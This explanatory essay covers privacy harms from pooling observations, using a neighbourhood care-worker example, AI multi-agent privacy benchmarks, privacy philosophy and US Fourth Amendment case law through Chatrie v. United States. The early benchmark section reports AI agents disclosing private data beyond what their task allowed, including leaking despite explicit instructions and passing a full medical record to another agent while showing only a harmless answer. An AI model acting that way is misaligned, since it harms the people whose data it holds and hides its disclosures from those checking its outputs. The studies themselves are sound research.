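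Later benchmarks focus more on accidental pooling. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) uses 265 workplace scenarios in which several users share one system, and deliberately excludes collusion and manipulation. For example, a colleague may need to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. Giving agents a memory made them better at leaving out information inappropriate for the task, but more information reached users who had no right to it. Dividing the data among agents substantially reduced violations, largely because the agents shared less overall.

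Sometimes the fault is in how the system looks things up. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a search of a shared memory returned another user's entries. A system could block this by dividing the memory by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership before using the results. For household agents, such checks would have to specify whose information an entry is. A note about the care worker would normally belong to the household that recorded her, so an ownership check would protect that household's control over the note without giving her any control over it.

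Agents can leak private information in messages to each other even when the final answer reveals none. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested 1,000 scenarios, half of them without an attacker, on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In systems with several agents, 68.8% of runs leaked information in messages between agents and 46.7% in shared memory. These systems leaked in only 27.2% of final answers, compared with 43.2% for single agents, so checking only the answers would make it seem that adding agents improved privacy. In one healthcare workflow, an agent sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned a harmless appointment confirmation.

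The benchmark counts any private field that an agent passes on unnecessarily, even if no outsider reads it. Its rates therefore measure how much material agents could pool, and are a weaker guide to how often anyone learns a secret. The researchers also recorded system logs but left them out of their main results.

Ogundoyin and Ikram studied where such messages go in 485 scenarios without malicious agents. Depending on how they arranged the agents, between 0% and 52.2% of cases disclosed protected information to agents that the arrangement had added. The 0% came from a two-agent layout with no added agents. The researchers then added a message filter that checked whether each recipient was allowed to have a given piece of information. Unauthorised disclosure fell from 96.7% to 29.25%, and 94.1% of permitted disclosures still got through. However, the filter checks each value separately,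 so it would pass both Ana's and Ben's locations to an agent allowed to have each of them.

Instructions alone may not prevent these leaks. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 200 collaborative tasks that depended on private information. Despite explicit instructions not to reveal the sensitive information, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of it and GPT-5 up to 35.1%.

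For logs and common providers, the closest experiment is *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026). An agent had to answer questions using a company's private documents and the public web, while an observer saw only its web searches. The observer could be a search provider or anyone with access to the search log. In one example, the agent first searched for a retailer's online traffic growth in 2020, then for something else that had been 15%. The observer could infer that the retailer's online traffic had grown by 15%, although neither search contained that fact.

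Across 1,001 such tasks, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of test runs when the agent used one small model, Qwen3-4B. A prompt warning the agent about leaks lowered the rate only to 25.5%, and training it only to answer better raised the rate to 51.8%. Training that rewarded both correct answers and privacy lowered the rate to 6.5%. After this training, the agent made more searches but named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%.

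In this experiment, the agent pools information for the observer unintentionally, but the observer deliberately draws inferences from it. The observer had every search from one task, in order, a setup that Gurung and colleagues describe as a stress test. They did not test an observer who sees only some searches, or one who receives a mixture from many users. A company whose model serves several households on one street would receive such a mixture. It would have to separate the requests about the care worker from everything else, but it could do so without any household's agent contacting another.

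## Is anyone harmed if every observation was made in plain view?

Any passer-by could see the care worker arrive at each front door, so someone could piece together her week without trespassing, hacking an account or lying. Some philosophers would conclude that she has nothing to complain about, and each step of their argument is hard to fault.

### The case that nobody is wronged

The philosopher Jesper Ryberg imagined Mrs. Aremac ("camera" spelled backwards), an old woman whose bad legs keep her from taking part in public life, so she watches the street from an armchair. She wrongs nobody by looking. Ryberg asked why a third-floor camera pointed at the same street should be any different. According to Lever (2007), in *Mrs. Aremac and the Camera*, he accepted that people have legitimate interests in privacy even in public places and that cameras can be morally problematic for other reasons,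 but he denied that they violate a right to privacy.

If Mrs. Aremac may see something, she may presumably also remember it, write it down and mention it to a neighbour. In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that people give up the right to keep something private when they let others look at it, or even when they leave it where others would have trouble not seeing it. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, disagree with her but point out that her reasoning seems to cover inferences too. If so, anyone who may look at your school photograph may also work out which school you went to and who your friends were.

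Combining facts then seems to be just thinking. Someone who knows when the care worker left one house and when she reached the next will probably wonder where she was in between. If learning each fact was innocent, it would be odd to say that drawing a conclusion from them was wrong.

Handing the work to software might even help her. In *"I've Got Nothing to Hide" and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2007) quotes Judge Richard Posner's view that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". Posner reasoned that a computer isn't sentient and that its sifting keeps most of the data from human readers. He also thought that people who complain about lost privacy mainly want to hide facts that would discredit them, much as sellers hide defects in their products.

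All this shows that no single step wronged her. To conclude that she wasn't wronged at all, we must also assume that permissible acts can't add up to a wrong. Pollution is a familiar counterexample. Solove notes that gradual pollution by many people often does more damage than one major spill.

### What shared sensing is good for

Defenders can also point to benefits, though the evidence for them is uneven. The count of dogs reunited with their owners through Search Party comes from Amazon itself, and it doesn't show how many would have got home anyway.

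The evidence here on the care of older people is mostly testimony. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 nannies, cleaners, carers and other domestic workers in the UK. One had put a camera in a parent's home, angled away from private spaces and the neighbours' property. Others said that cameras could improve the care of children and elderly people, or settle disputes. Nobody measured whether the cameras prevented injuries.

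There is better evidence on whether cameras help solve crimes. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) examined 251,195 crimes recorded on Britain's railways. Investigators had footage in 45% of cases and judged it useful in 29% of all cases. Doorbell cameras may be less useful, because railway companies run their cameras professionally.

Most of these uses don't require collecting many observations. A search for a lost dog is short, and an app that watches for falls needs to monitor only the resident's own home. Detectives may have to follow a suspect across many cameras, but they start from a crime. None of these uses requires neighbours to keep a year of the care worker's visits in one place, so their benefits support answering particular requests much more strongly than keeping a standing pooled record.

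### A fact that nobody chose to reveal

Lever replies to Ryberg that Mrs. Aremac, the old woman at the window, pays attention only some of the time, whereas a camera watches continuously. A camera is more like a prying neighbour who spends less time at the window but notices more, and who might well threaten people's privacy. Lever also argues that governments, because of their power, need a justification for watching a street that an old woman does not. This argument applies only partly to household agents, since neighbours can't arrest anyone. Lever does not say that street cameras violate rights. That would depend on what they prevent and whether anything milder would work.

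Sustained scrutiny still covers only what is visible, whereas Solove is concerned with facts that no onlooker saw. He uses "aggregation" to mean combining small, seemingly innocuous pieces of data, and the wrong is that whoever combines them learns something their subject would want to conceal. An earlier article of his, quoted in Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, puts more weight on expectation: the combined data can reveal facts that a person "did not expect would be known about her" when the separate pieces were collected. The care worker let number 22 see her leave and number 31 see her arrive, but she let neither of them see her at the clinic.

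Rumbold and Wilson use a similar point against Thomson. They agree that people can waive their right to privacy by making something public, but deny that anyone can waive it unintentionally. On their view, a fact about someone stays protected if that person didn't know others could infer it and would not have wanted it known.

Their main example is Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the people who wrote the tweets. The charity said that privacy was "not an issue" because the tweets were public. It withdrew the app permanently nine days after the launch, following a public outcry.

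One difficulty with this view is that an observer can't easily tell what other people realised could be inferred about them. Another is that the protection may shrink as surveillance spreads. Once everyone on the street knows what pooled doorbell recordings reveal, the care worker can no longer say she had no idea, although she still has to walk down the street to do her job.

Aggregation in Solove's sense reveals nothing until someone reads the combined record or software is used to draw conclusions from it. But he describes a second problem, exclusion, which starts as soon as the record exists. People can't find out how others are using information about them, or correct it. He compares this to Kafka's *The Trial*, where the protagonist suffers from powerlessness rather than inhibition. Solove concedes that aggregation is not much of a problem for someone who truly has nothing to hide.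 Exclusion can still hurt that person, for instance if the software has misidentified her as a colleague.

Solove argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) that inference blurs the line between collecting and processing data, which lets companies get around many legal protections. A rule about what each doorbell may record would not cover the clinic visit, because no doorbell recorded it.

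Critics object that Solove catalogues privacy problems without saying what makes them problems of privacy. *Distinguishing Privacy Law* describes a field that has given up defining its own subject. The philosopher Andrei Marmor, whose account Rumbold and Wilson adopt, offers a definition that grounds the right to privacy in people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves, including showing different sides of themselves to different people. The care worker appears at her clients' doors as a punctual professional and at the clinic perhaps as a patient, and the pooled record takes away her choice about who sees which side of her.

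### Information that leaves its setting

For the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, the wrong lies in where the information goes. She rejects the idea that personal information is "up for grabs" once someone leaves the private sphere. Under her theory of contextual integrity, every setting has norms about information, in public as well as at home. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, list five things that such a norm specifies, and pooling changes most of them for the care worker:

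| | Number 22's own log | The pooled record |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The care worker | The care worker and, indirectly, her clients |
| Sender | Number 22's doorbell | Number 22's agent |
| Receiver | The household at number 22 | Other households on the street |
| Type of information | When she visited this client | Her whole route and a likely clinic visit |
| Rule for passing it on | Clients may know when their own carer comes | No accepted rule lets clients track her between visits |

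In Nissenbaum's method, a flow of information that breaks the norms is a warning, and the next step is to assess how it affects the purposes of the setting and people's wider interests. Suppose the care worker didn't turn up at number 31 and didn't answer her phone. Asking number 22 when she left would help both her and the client waiting for her. But routinely tracking her between visits would do little to improve care.

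In Register and colleagues' summary of the theory, the receiver can be a system, so the norm is broken as soon as number 22's log reaches another household's agent, even if no person reads it. If the log never leaves number 22, the theory gives much less reason to object to it.

Norms can also change, which makes this theory less secure. Register and colleagues note that AI systems may themselves change the norms. If agents swapped visitor logs for a few years, many households would come to see this as normal. Someone could still object that it harms carers or their clients, but could no longer say that it surprised anybody.

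### The protection of being hard to find

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, write that obscurity protects people even when nothing about them is secret. Information is obscure, in their sense, when it is hard to find or understand, and people rely on this when they decide what to do in public. Surveillance harms them by making information easier to find and piece together.

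Before the agents pooled their logs, someone curious about what the care worker did on Wednesdays would have had to stand in the street for weeks or question several households, and somebody would probably have asked him why he wanted to know. Now he only has to type one question. Pooling the logs wrongs her by removing that effort, and it does so as soon as the record becomes searchable, even if nobody searches it. At that point she has lost a safeguard but has not yet suffered anything it protected her from.

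A sceptic could say that combining scattered observations of a person used to take effort only because technology was limited, and that nobody has a right to keep it difficult. Library catalogues and search engines also make information easier to find. A defence of obscurity therefore needs a further reason to protect some kinds of information and not others, such as the danger of a stranger knowing where a woman will be at 10:15.

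Even so, the idea is useful because it is narrow. Hartzog (2021), in *What Is Privacy?*, argues that a single broad definition of privacy leads lawmakers to write vague rules that cover both too much and too little. A narrower question, such as how long a stranger would take to reconstruct someone's week, can at least be answered.

### When only software reads the record

Posner's claim that a computer cannot invade privacy depends on what counts as access. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a person or machine acquires information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. Some philosophers hold that only strong access diminishes privacy, so a recording that nobody watches would not diminish it.

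Weak access can still have consequences. Register and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that uses personal information to reject a job application without human involvement. A household's agent could similarly treat the 75-minute gap as a sign of unreliability and suggest a different carer. Posner's point answers the carer's complaint that someone has seen her, but she could still object to the agent's judgment of her.

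We can also be less sure than in 2005 that software never understands what it processes. Register and colleagues think AI agents may be capable of strong access relatively soon if it only requires grasping the meaning of information. They consider this less likely, though possible, if strong access requires conscious experience. An agent that writes "probably attends the clinic on Wednesdays" is at least doing something different from the searches for names and phone numbers that Posner had in mind.

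### Five harms

Citron and Solove (2022) list thwarted expectations, lack of control, chilling effects, discrimination and damaged relationships as separate privacy harms. With pooled cameras, some harms require an accurate record and someone to read it, but others can occur without either.

**Exposure** needs both. Somebody learns a true fact that the care worker or a client had kept from them, such as the clinic visit or the hours when the client at number 9 is alone. Often there is no identifiable financial loss or injury. *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) analysed 369 privacy incidents reported by members of the public, and most of the harms were fear and a loss of psychological safety. The paper covers digital privacy in general, so its results can't show how often cameras cause such fear.

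Stalking or control requires only one person with a motive and access to the records. Solove recounts how a stalker killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer after getting her address from motor-vehicle records, and how another killed Amy Boyer after a database company supplied her work address. He calls such cases exceptional. But those records gave only an address, and a pooled log of visits would also show when someone was there.

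Control can also come from someone the victim sees every day. One nanny told He and colleagues that an employer had slapped a co-worker after seeing her on camera using her phone. When the employer demanded the nanny's own phone, she handed it over at once. In England, Dr Mary Fairhurst left her home of more than twenty years because she was so distressed that a neighbour's cameras could pick up her movements and conversations, according to RIAA Barker Gillette's *Security camera neighbour comes unstuck*.

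**Inhibited behaviour** can occur even without a working camera. Open University's *Privacy Harms* explains that people can feel embarrassed or censor themselves merely because they believe someone is watching. Even a false rumour that the doorbells on a street share their logs could therefore change how people behave there.

"You start to act for the camera, not for yourself," one worker told He and colleagues. Others hid their faces, lowered their voices or avoided personal conversations near the devices, and one stood with her back to the camera to text in private. The researchers interviewed a small sample of people who regularly encountered AI cameras or speakers both at work and at home. They did not interview employers or inspect any devices. Their study shows how monitoring can change someone's behaviour, but not how common this is. Most of the cameras were also inside an employer's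 home rather than pooled along a street.

Records of what people actually did are rarer. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. This evidence doesn't rely on people's memories, but reading an encyclopedia under government surveillance is very different from walking past a neighbour's doorbell camera. Solove admits that concrete evidence of behaviour deterred by surveillance is often very hard to find. Some deterrence is also welcome, such as when a camera keeps a burglar away.

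**Wrong inferences** do harm only once a person or program reads the record, but the record doesn't have to be true. Workers in the UK study feared that a missed alert, a break or a step out of the frame would look like laziness. Some worried that employers would use a camera's crying detection to measure how fast they reached the baby. The plain-view defence is weakest here. The neighbours may have a right to note what they see, but none of them saw the clinic appointment that the software wrongly inferred when it confused two women in matching tunics.

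**Unequal power** exists even before anyone looks at the recordings, because the owner chooses the settings and the bystander has to accept them. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examined the privacy policies of 20 doorbell and camera brands. All 20 fully met the study's criteria on what data they collect, owners' control over it, storage and sharing, and legal compliance. Eleven clearly acknowledged that the devices might record bystanders, five did so partly and four did not. (The paper's text says a minority of brands acknowledge bystanders, which doesn't match its brand-by-brand results.) Eight had a partial mechanism for notifying bystanders and letting them object, and the other 12 had none.

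Many of the policies just told owners to obey the law and get any consent they needed. Liu and colleagues read only English-language policies from major brands, and a policy is weak evidence of what a company does. But the pattern isn't confined to those brands. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 49 apps in *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* and found that none of the policies, for any type of device, explicitly recognised bystanders as people with their own data rights.

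A bystander who depends on the owner for work is even less able to object. Some migrant workers in the UK interview study felt unable to refuse jobs with intrusive cameras because they feared losing their income or visa or being blacklisted by an agency. But a few felt safer with cameras, particularly where they had a clear agreement with the employer, and one complained and got a camera moved out of a bedroom. Several had cameras in their own homes, and one of them moved the doorbell camera, limited its face recognition and put stickers on the front door to warn passersby.

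## When do US courts treat many observations as one search?

Since the 1980s, US courts have faced a version of the care worker's problem in which the observers are police officers. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and officers generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search under it. The amendment doesn't bind private neighbours, so it would not stop the households on her street from pooling their logs. But judges applying it have had to decide whether observations that are each lawful without a warrant can together require one. The latest major ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026.

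Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the FBI had recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth, the main test for a search has been whether officers intruded on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. Courts have traditionally applied that test to one act at a time, which the law professor Orin Kerr calls the sequential approach in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). In his example, an officer sees expensive stereo equipment in an apartment, moves it to find the serial number and writes the number down. A court treats moving the equipment and recording the number as separate acts.

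A judge who considers each act separately will find no search if no single act is one, however much the officer learns in total. The judge can then overlook what the acts reveal together, like an inspector who examines ten agents one at a time, finds a random bit in each, and concludes that they hold no secret, when the bits combined would reveal one.

### From one car journey to 28 days

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car was going. The defendant warned that this reasoning would let the police watch any citizen they liked. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" could apply if technology made more sweeping surveillance possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it ruled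 that using a beeper to find out whether something was inside a private home was a search.

GPS let police track a car without driving behind it. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that tracking a car for 28 days was, taken as a whole, a search. The judges accepted that a stranger might see any one of the car's trips, but reasoned that no stranger would see all of them, and that a month of trips reveals habits that a single trip does not. On the day of the ruling, Kerr gave the name "mosaic theory" to the view that many observations, each lawful alone, can together be a search. Government lawyers had long used the same metaphor in secrecy cases to justify withholding harmless-looking documents that an enemy could piece together.

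When the case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), the majority avoided the issue by ruling that officers had conducted a search when they trespassed on the car to attach the tracker. But five justices wrote or joined separate opinions that supported some form of the mosaic theory.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote for four of the justices. He argued that before computers, following somebody for weeks was so difficult and expensive that the police rarely did it, so people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording their every movement. This is close to Hartzog and Selinger's argument that people rely on being hard to find. Alito thought that short-term tracking on public roads was still acceptable and that four weeks was too long, but he did not say when tracking became a search. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing alone, asked whether people expect the government to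 record and combine their movements at all, and warned that even short-term monitoring could reveal a great deal.

Elena Kagan was one of the three justices who joined Alito's opinion. Fourteen years later, she wrote the majority opinion in *Chatrie*, in which the Court refused to distinguish between short and long periods, and Alito dissented.

### Kerr's objections to counting

Suppose a detective interested in the care worker watches her from the pavement on Monday, and a colleague follows her for an hour on Wednesday. A month later, an officer investigating a different crime asks a shop for footage that happens to show her. A judge using the sequential approach considers each of these observations separately, while a judge using the mosaic theory must first decide which of them to consider together.

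Kerr argues that the mosaic theory gives courts no good way to determine when to treat many observations as one search. They would need to decide which surveillance methods count, whether to combine the work of different officers or separate investigations, and how long the surveillance must last. If a month of GPS tracking is a search and a day is not, tracking must become a search at some point in between, but the justices did not explain in *Jones* how to find that point.

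Officers need to know before they start whether their observations will count as a search. An officer who attaches a tracker on the first of the month can't easily tell whether he needs a warrant if the tracking becomes a search only on the ninth or the nineteenth. If he applies for one anyway, he has to describe specifically what he will search, which is hard when the search consists of many different acts. Kerr also asks who could challenge such a search in court, and whether judges should exclude the evidence from it.

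He thought the technology would be obsolete by the time courts settled these questions, and that the theory would discourage legislatures from passing privacy laws. Within months of *Jones*, a federal court in Maryland rejected the theory for phone-location records, while a judge on Montana's supreme court suggested applying it to public cameras. The FBI's general counsel told a law school audience that the *Jones* opinions were causing significant turmoil inside the bureau.

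Kerr accepted that the concern behind the theory was legitimate. If new technology required more protection, he wanted courts to declare that certain acts are always searches, as the Supreme Court had done in *Katz* with eavesdropping on a phone booth call. An officer could then look up the rule for each act without adding up earlier observations.

Alito had already offered a partial reply in *Jones* when he wrote that officers who are unsure whether they will track somebody for too long can always get a warrant. That doesn't help a judge who must rule on an officer who did not ask for one. It also doesn't solve the grouping problem, because the officer who requested the shop's footage may not have known about the other two.

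A stronger reply is that Kerr's alternative has problems too. If GPS tracking is always a search, officers need a warrant to track a car for ten minutes, even though they could follow it for that long without one. If it is never a search on public roads, they may track anyone for a year without a warrant. The mosaic theory is meant to avoid both results, but it leaves unclear how much tracking counts as a search.

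### Records that a company already holds

In *Knotts* and *Jones*, the police had to place a device in or on a car. Phones record their owners' movements without any help from the police, and a company usually holds the records. Under the third-party doctrine, information voluntarily given to a business generally loses Fourth Amendment protection, so for decades a challenge to a police request for these records would have failed. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). In both cases, the Court reasoned that the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

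*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited that rule. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a wireless carrier, without a warrant, to hand over a week of records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter. The records showed roughly where he was each time his phone connected to a cell site. The Supreme Court held that obtaining them was a search.

The justices built on the two separate opinions in *Jones*, but phone records worried them more than GPS trackers. People carry their phones into places their cars don't go, such as homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. An officer must also choose a suspect before using a tracker, which then records only later movements. Carriers keep records on everybody, so an officer can pick a person today and find out where that person was last year.

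They declined to apply the third-party doctrine for two reasons. A log of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers. People also don't share the log in any ordinary sense, because their phones create it automatically and they can hardly live without a phone.

In *Carpenter*, the Court held that obtaining seven days of records was enough to count as a search, but left open whether the police could get a shorter period without a warrant. Courts that received cases about six days, or two hours, would therefore have to guess where the line was.

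Fairbanks (2021), in *Masterpiece or Mess*, described lower-court judges struggling with the mess that the Supreme Court's recent efforts had created. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a later survey in the Texas Law Review, gave a more optimistic account. It found that many federal and state courts had followed *Carpenter* in looking at the nature of the information rather than the amount. This approach allows clear rules for each type of data, which would answer much of Kerr's objection. If phone-location records are the kind of data that can reveal a person's life, a judge doesn't need to decide which days' records to group together.

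But the approach had still not led judges to agree when *Chatrie* reached the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. A three-judge panel ruled, with one dissent, that obtaining two hours of location data was not a search. The full court then reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

### Two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements

On 20 May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police could not identify him, but he had appeared to be talking on a phone as he approached. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to find out whose phones were in a given place at a given time. Google received its first such warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

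The data came from Location History, a Google service that more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the phone wasn't in use. Google first gave the police anonymous data on the 19 users whose phones were within 150 metres of the credit union during the half hour before and after the robbery. The police then received two hours of movements for nine of them, inside and outside that area. Finally, they asked for the names of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

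The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search when they obtained his data. Four justices joined Kagan's opinion, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan began by comparing the records with Carpenter's:

| | Carpenter's carrier records | Chatrie's Location History |
|---|---|---|
| Period in the ruling | 7 days | 2 hours |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres |
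| Records per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Could show which floor the phone was on | No | Yes, as an estimate |
| How recording began | Automatically | After the user switched it on |

Location History was clearly more precise, but the police obtained much less of it. Two hours at one record every two minutes is about 60 records, compared with about 700 in a week at Carpenter's average rate. The government relied mainly on this difference, arguing that a few hours of data reveal little about someone's life and that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show why the person went.

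Kagan replied that one trip can be enough. Quoting Sotomayor's opinion in *Jones*, she listed places such as a psychiatrist's office, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer's office. The police could also use a geofence to find out who attended a political rally. The two hours of data in this case showed users' trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

Kagan also denied that the Fourth Amendment has ever depended on how much the police learn. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the FBI's recordings in *Katz* were a search even though they lasted just 18 minutes. The government conceded that tracking someone into a home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan answered that officers can't know in advance what they will find, so whether they are conducting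 a search can't depend on what they find.

In footnote 9, Kagan explained what would go wrong with a time threshold. The Court would have to decide whether the limit was two hours, six hours, a day or six days, and when the clock resets. With a six-hour limit, an officer could request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. He would get 12 hours of data with only a 30-minute gap, and neither request would exceed the limit. If state and federal officers were both investigating, each might get a separate allowance. Kerr asked versions of these questions in 2012 about periods, officers and investigations, and Kagan used them as a reason to have no threshold at all.

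Kagan goes further in her argument about the database, where she explains why a short request can be a serious intrusion. Google held a record of every user's movements, in public and in private, for as long as the service had been on. The police chose two hours from that record after they knew when the robbery had happened. She called this ability to choose "more a practical benefit to the government than a limit". On this view, the size of the intrusion depends on everything the police could have looked up, so asking for only two hours does not reduce it.

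Gorsuch asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two was a search when an officer could have followed him for just as long without a warrant. One answer is that an officer in a car has to choose whom to follow before anything happens and can't go back to follow somebody else. Google's records allowed the police to follow all 19 people after the event.

A weakness of this argument is that a geofence warrant doesn't give the police the whole database, and Google searched it for them. The danger Kagan described comes from what officers could demand if they didn't need a warrant. When Alito stressed how limited the request was, she answered that the warrant had limited it, and that without a warrant requirement nothing would restrict the next request.

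### What counts as sharing

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location. Unlike a carrier's records, Location History was optional, and only about a third of Google's account holders used it.

Kagan doubted the figure, which seemed to include millions of people in countries where collecting the data was illegal. More importantly, she thought it was the wrong thing to measure. Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely the service would record them. Almost everything on a smartphone requires an opt-in, including sending an email, so a rule that removed protection after each one would leave very little protected. She concluded that people do not give up their privacy by using their phones in ordinary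 ways.

Burdette (2026), writing in a Harvard law journal before the ruling, urged the Court to adapt the third-party doctrine to a world where people often have no real choice. Daniel Solove thinks the Court has now nearly abolished the doctrine. In his essay *Is the Fourth Amendment Third Party Doctrine Dead?* (TeachPrivacy, 2026), he finds three limits on it in the opinion. The doctrine might not apply if the data is an exhaustive chronicle of someone's life, and it probably doesn't apply if people can't avoid sharing the data in daily life or if they regard the data as their own.

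Solove also argues that bank accounts and landline phones were indispensable in the 1970s, and that their users weren't freely sharing data with the companies either. If he is right, *Miller* and *Smith* are hard to reconcile with *Chatrie*, but the Court did not overrule them. It is also unsettled whether the police can avoid the ruling by buying the data. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers "maybe" to whether the government may still buy personal data from brokers.

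The decision did not settle whether the police had acted unlawfully, because they had a warrant. A valid warrant needs probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence, and must describe the search specifically. The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether each of the three steps met those requirements.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps did not. The warrant allowed officers to choose which users to investigate further without going back to a magistrate. The officers had first asked for more data and account information on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even if the appeals court agrees with Jackson, Chatrie could still lose, because courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant.

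### Gorsuch's property route and the dissents

Gorsuch would have dropped the reasonable-expectations test, which he thinks leaves judges with only their own sense of what people should expect. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects", and he argued that Location History was one of Chatrie's effects, or personal property. Google's terms described it as the user's information. Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie still owned the data after storing it with Google, just as you still own your car after handing the keys to a valet.

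This approach avoids counting hours, because looking through even one page of someone's diary is a search. But no other justice adopted it. In *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine* (Dorf on Law, 2026), law professor Matthew Tokson finds that remarkable, since Chatrie's lawyers had made property their lead argument and Location History was unusually easy for users to control. He thinks the law of property in data is too uncertain a basis for Fourth Amendment protection, and that a strict property approach would leave much sensitive information unprotected, such as web browsing records.

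It would also do little for bystanders. The care worker can't edit or delete number 22's recordings of her, so by Gorsuch's criteria they look like number 22's property. The part of Kagan's reasoning that relies on people using Location History as a personal journal has the same limit.

Alito rejected the property argument for a different reason. He wrote that even if Chatrie owned Google's files, the police had received a spreadsheet of facts drawn from those files, and nobody owns historical facts about their own location at a given hour.

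Alito mainly objected that the majority had removed every limit that *Carpenter* set. Carpenter's records covered a long period, showed his movements everywhere and were created without any choice on his part, while Chatrie's covered two hours, started from a public place and existed because he had turned on an optional service. Alito could not say exactly how long tracking can last and still count as brief, but he was sure that two hours did. He would still have required a warrant for a week or more of sensitive location data that a company had collected without the person's choice.

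Alito also argued that the majority's objection about line-drawing applied to its own position. Modern bank records can show which doctors people visit and which political and religious groups they give money to, yet under *Miller* the police can still get them without a warrant. Alito asked what would now happen to Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The majority did not need to answer because the case was about phone locations, but its reasons for protecting them seem to apply to at least some of these other records. If so, *Chatrie* has replaced a line between long and short periods with a line between types of data, which may be just as hard to draw.

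Alito thought that the Court should not have decided the question, because the good-faith exception would almost certainly defeat Chatrie anyway and Google had since moved the data onto users' phones, which made this kind of warrant obsolete. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only that part of the dissent. Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagreed with that part but joined much of the rest, because she believed that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. She had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*, however. At least six of the nine justices, Barrett and the five in the majority, therefore accept that a long record of somebody's movements can deserve protection even when a company holds it.

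### Is the mosaic theory finished?

*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the ruling could end the mosaic theory in practice. This is largely right for phone-location records. The theory applies when each act of observation is lawful alone, but after *Chatrie* even one request for two hours of these records is a search, so judges have no individually lawful observations to add up.

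This is also the kind of rule Kerr asked for in 2012, one that treats a certain act as a search every time, but he did not want it applied to these records. *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government, and his book on the subject had argued that phone users voluntarily disclose such data to Google. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, he called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy on their phones than in their homes.

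But Kagan relied on accumulation to reach her rule. She worried that the government could reconstruct anybody's movements from an "all-encompassing database", and compared this to a panopticon, a prison where one guard can watch every inmate. That argument would have been much weaker if Google had kept only the two hours around the robbery, though her points about private homes and sensitive visits would still have applied. So the better reading is that the Court kept the mosaic theory's concern about accumulation but stopped measuring how much of the record the police took.

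That reading leaves a gap when no database already exists. In Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), Tokson supports ignoring duration when the police look back through stored records, because those records already cover people's entire lives, but he thinks ignoring it everywhere would be a mistake. An officer may photograph a house from the pavement without a warrant. If duration never matters, a hidden camera filming the same house for months would seem lawful too, unless courts go to the other extreme and treat the photograph as a search.

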